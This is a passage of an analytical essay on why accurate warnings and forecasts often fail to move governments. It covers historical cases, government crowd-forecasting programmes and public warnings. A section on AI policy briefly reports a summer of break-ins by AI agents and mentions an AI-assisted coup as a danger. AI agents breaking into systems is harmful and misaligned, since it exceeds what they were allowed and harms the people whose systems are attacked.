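| Russia's war with Georgia, August 2008 | Diplomats and analysts saw rising tension over Georgia's breakaway regions | European and US governments | Germany proposed a peace plan for one region, Abkhazia, in July |
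| Russia's seizure of Crimea, early 2014 | In September 2013 a Kremlin adviser said Russia might intervene if Ukraine signed an agreement with the EU | EU and Ukrainian governments | The EU went on preparing the agreement; Ukraine suspended it in November |
| COVID-19, early 2020 | Scientists and some forecasters warned of a pandemic | UK and US governments, among others | The UK did not consider a lockdown in depth early on |
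| Russia's invasion of Ukraine, February 2022 | US intelligence forecast the invasion and its likely timing | Allies, Russia and the public | Governments planned sanctions, but imposed the most important ones afterwards |

The Rwandan warning was only one informant's claim at the time, though it looks unmistakable now. The UN had also recently lost peacekeepers in Somalia after trying to inspect militias' weapons. Meyer and his co-authors use Rwanda to discuss hindsight bias, in which people who know the outcome think the warnings were clearer than they were. An office could avoid this bias by recording every forecast when it receives it, including those that turn out wrong.

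Mukesh Kapila, a UN official, risked his career by speaking about Darfur on BBC radio. He got the attention he wanted, but the Security Council took another four months to set its deadline. Diplomacy over Georgia concentrated on Abkhazia, but the war began in South Ossetia, the other breakaway region. The 2013 warning about Ukraine was hard to interpret because it came from Russia, which had a reason to bluff. So a simple lack of will among officials explains two of these four cases less well than their reputation suggests.

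COVID-19 supports both explanations. *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (Institute for Progress, 2023) reports that one of the earliest warnings came from an anonymous Metaculus user, who would have had no standing with ministers. British scientists had that standing, but Meyer cites a Reuters investigation that found they did not state their fears forcefully. Officials also planned for flu, partly because that was the epidemic they knew, and many remembered the accusation that Britain had overreacted to swine flu in 2009. Leaders in many Asian countries had planned for more dangerous viruses.

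Imperial College's model of the epidemic had more influence. It estimated how many people might die under each policy ministers were considering, so they could use it to choose a response. A language-model forecaster could produce such a comparison in minutes, though its estimates of a policy's effects are still unreliable.

Explanations may have helped more than probabilities. Michael Story, a superforecaster, said that Dominic Cummings, then the British prime minister's chief adviser, found qualitative information among the most useful material he circulated during the pandemic. It described what was happening, which helped officials think through their options. This account is second-hand, but Story had no obvious reason to invent a point against his own profession.

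Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine is the best evidence that accurate and early warnings aren't enough to make governments act in time. The director of the CIA flew to Moscow to deliver the warning, and the US declassified intelligence unusually quickly. Yet most military aid came after Russian troops had crossed the border. Some of the delay in responding was deliberate. Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, argued in January 2022 that sanctions would lose their power to deter Russia if the US imposed them too soon. That argument applies less well to weapons, which Ukraine needed before the attack.

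The officer writing in The Cipher Brief led a company's intelligence team at the time and says the team forecast the start of the war to within 24 hours. The company moved its people in time. Its decision was easier than a government's because moving staff is cheap and reversible and didn't require an ally's consent.

Public forecasters would have been a poor substitute for the intelligence agencies before Russia invaded Ukraine. US intelligence described the risk of an invasion as notable in early December 2021, but Metaculus users did not put it above 50 per cent until mid-February 2022. On 18 February they gave only a 15 per cent chance that Russian troops would enter Kyiv. An AI forecaster that reads public sources might have been just as late.

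### Forecasting inside governments

Several governments have tried to build forecasting into their own work, using crowds of people instead of machines. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) lists 14 US programmes launched since 1994, 11 of which had closed. The classified prediction market had also lost its funding. Some of the 14 were temporary research projects, so closure doesn't always mean failure. But the paper found that some programmes had advanced the science without a clear user in mind.

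The stated purpose of INFER, a forecasting platform, was to give US policymakers early warning. It grew out of a platform at Georgetown University, and the University of Maryland launched the public version in February 2022 with questions on AI, quantum computing and biotechnology. RAND took it over in 2024 and renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative. By August 2026 the programme had ended, leaving a read-only archive. Over its life, 3,433 people submitted 200,901 forecasts on 409 questions. RAND says the forecasts informed its research and policy analysis, but that doesn't show that they changed a decision.

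The closure also undermined proposals to revive the idea. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* had suggested RAND's initiative as one of two organisations that could develop a new pilot for the intelligence agencies. RAND still sees a role for forecasting, and *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) presents it as a complement to analysts' existing methods.

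Ciocca and her co-authors asked interviewees how likely the US government was to adopt a crowd forecasting platform within five to ten years, and the average answer was 74 per cent. The ten years run into the 2030s, so the government could still adopt one in that time.

In Britain, Cosmic Bazaar did better at attracting people. The government created it in 2020 to make its intelligence analysis more rigorous, and by April 2021 it had collected over 10,000 forecasts from 1,300 people in 41 departments and several allied countries. Their only reward was a place in the accuracy rankings. INFER (2023) announced a joint project in which forecasters on INFER and Cosmic Bazaar would answer the same questions about science and technology.

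What happened next is less clear. In August 2024 the Cabinet Office (2024) was looking for a company to supply a crowd forecasting platform. *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers*, by the director of the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, says that Britain closed its "internal forecasting market". That probably means Cosmic Bazaar, although it polled its users rather than running a market. In any case, participation is a poor measure of success, because a platform can attract forecasters from 41 departments without any department using the forecasts.

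The director of the Swift Centre, a former Treasury official, says a minister's private office or a senior official would probably send back a submission containing a raw percentage as too technical. If the percentage did reach the minister, the minister might not know what to do with it, and some ministers he worked with couldn't read a graph properly. He thinks numbers are useful mainly because they expose disagreement, for instance when two people in the same meeting turn out to be 40 points apart. He also says that funders have spent tens of millions of dollars on platforms and reports that few officials read. The Swift Centre runs forecasting workshops for governments, so it would gain if the money went to training instead, but his account of the clearance process fits what US interviewees said about analysts' lack of incentives.

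The Czech pilot dealt with these problems. From 2022 Czech Priorities, a non-profit, approached ministries and other bodies one at a time, asked what they needed to know, and then put two to four questions on each subject to about 100 forecasters. It worked with 15 partners, including the Czech education and health ministries. Partners seldom acted on forecasts they expected to be useful only in a general way. Forecasts had more effect when they fed into a study or strategy the ministry was already working on, and when the team held a meeting afterwards to plan how to use them.

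Its forecast of Ukrainian refugees is the best documented case of a government using this kind of forecast. After the invasion, widely quoted estimates were that tens of thousands of people would arrive by the end of 2022. The forecasters' work led to two scenarios, 300,000 and 500,000, and over 430,000 came. Several ministries used a study based on those scenarios when they designed housing, education and employment programmes. This account comes from the organisers themselves. The forecast was also made after the invasion had begun, so it helped the ministries prepare for the consequences of a disaster rather than prevent one.

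The number of people taking part in the pilot each week fell from about 160 to about 40 over six months, partly because the questions that mattered to ministries were narrow and hard to research. AI forecasters would solve the participation problem, but someone in the ministry would still have to want to meet and discuss the forecasts. In *Forecasting in Policymaking*, Spokojny (2022) doubts that policymakers will change their minds because of forecasts they had no part in making, and suggests asking forecasters to compare specific policy options instead.

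### What has moved governments on AI

No government appears to have published an account of a probability forecast changing one of its decisions about AI. The closest case is OpenAI's pause of some Astra work in August 2026, when it couldn't rule out that the model was Critical. OpenAI acted before the danger had caused harm, but "can't rule out" is not a probability, and the company was following its own policy.

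The June export order on Anthropic's models is harder to classify. The US government apparently acted on cybersecurity concerns about what the models might allow people to do, but nothing published shows that anyone in the government had quantified that risk.

Responses to incidents are easier to find than responses to warnings. OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face attack, and Australia is considering a reporting duty after the Medicare breach. An incident is hard to dispute because it has a date and a victim. It also gives officials more reason to act, because people will blame them personally if the same thing happens again.

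General warnings have produced weaker measures. On 23 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, briefed the UN Security Council on the dangers of AI, according to the Associated Press. Six days later, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The agency's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. The accord followed a summer of break-ins by AI agents, so it isn't possible to tell whether the warnings or the incidents did more to bring it about.

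Britain has had similar warnings but has not passed a law on the most advanced models. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September listed no frontier AI bill, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive one.

Waiting for incidents can work for dangers that start small, such as hacking and fraud, because a minor case can prompt governments to protect against a major one. It is a poor strategy for an AI-assisted coup, which may leave nobody able to respond. Relying on past incidents also misleads officials about what to expect, as experience with flu did before COVID-19. A government whose only experience of AI danger is agents breaking into websites may prepare well for that but poorly for other dangers.

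Forecasts could still improve responses to incidents. Meyer argues that governments acted to prevent ethnic conflict in Macedonia in 2001 partly because the war in nearby Kosovo was fresh in their minds. For a few weeks after a bad AI incident, ministers can be similarly willing to act. An office that had already used forecasts to identify the most serious dangers could have a draft law and a budget ready by then.

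### Warning the public

People whose warnings fail to persuade officials can go to the public, as Kapila did. The virologist Jonathan Ball has suggested that scientists should have done so over COVID-19, because then "maybe politicians would have taken this a bit more seriously". The Institute for Progress says that a public forecast also creates common knowledge. Ten officials may each privately fear an attack and wait for someone else to say so first, but once a forecast is public, each knows that the others have seen it.

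Publicity seems most likely to force action when the government could do something specific and voters know whose job it is. If a public forecast put the chance of an attack on one city's water at 30 per cent, people would ask the utility whether it had patched its software. Voters would have nobody in particular to question about a 5 per cent forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2050. Even when voters know whom to question and the government could act, going public can damage the warner's career. The US Navy removed Captain Brett Crozier from command of an aircraft carrier in 2020 after he copied too many people into a warning about COVID-19 on board.

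People may also disbelieve a public warning because of who gives it. Some US officials discounted early warnings about the coronavirus because they thought the people warning them were politically biased about China. People may likewise doubt the heads of AI companies, who sell the systems they warn about and may support rules that might hurt smaller rivals. An independent body with a published forecasting record would be easier to believe.

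A warning that people believe can itself cause harm. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, President Volodymyr Zelensky played down the danger in public. He later told the Washington Post that openly preparing Ukrainians for war would have cost the economy $7 billion a month. If the water office published a 30 per cent forecast of an attack, residents might empty the shops of bottled water within hours, even if no attack came.

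Risk estimates can also have almost no effect on people's decisions. Samotin and colleagues cite a study in which telling homeowners their flood risk barely changed their willingness to buy flood insurance. A public warning is therefore more useful if it includes something people can do. The water office could ask residents to store three days' drinking water, and could give shops a few days' notice to order more.
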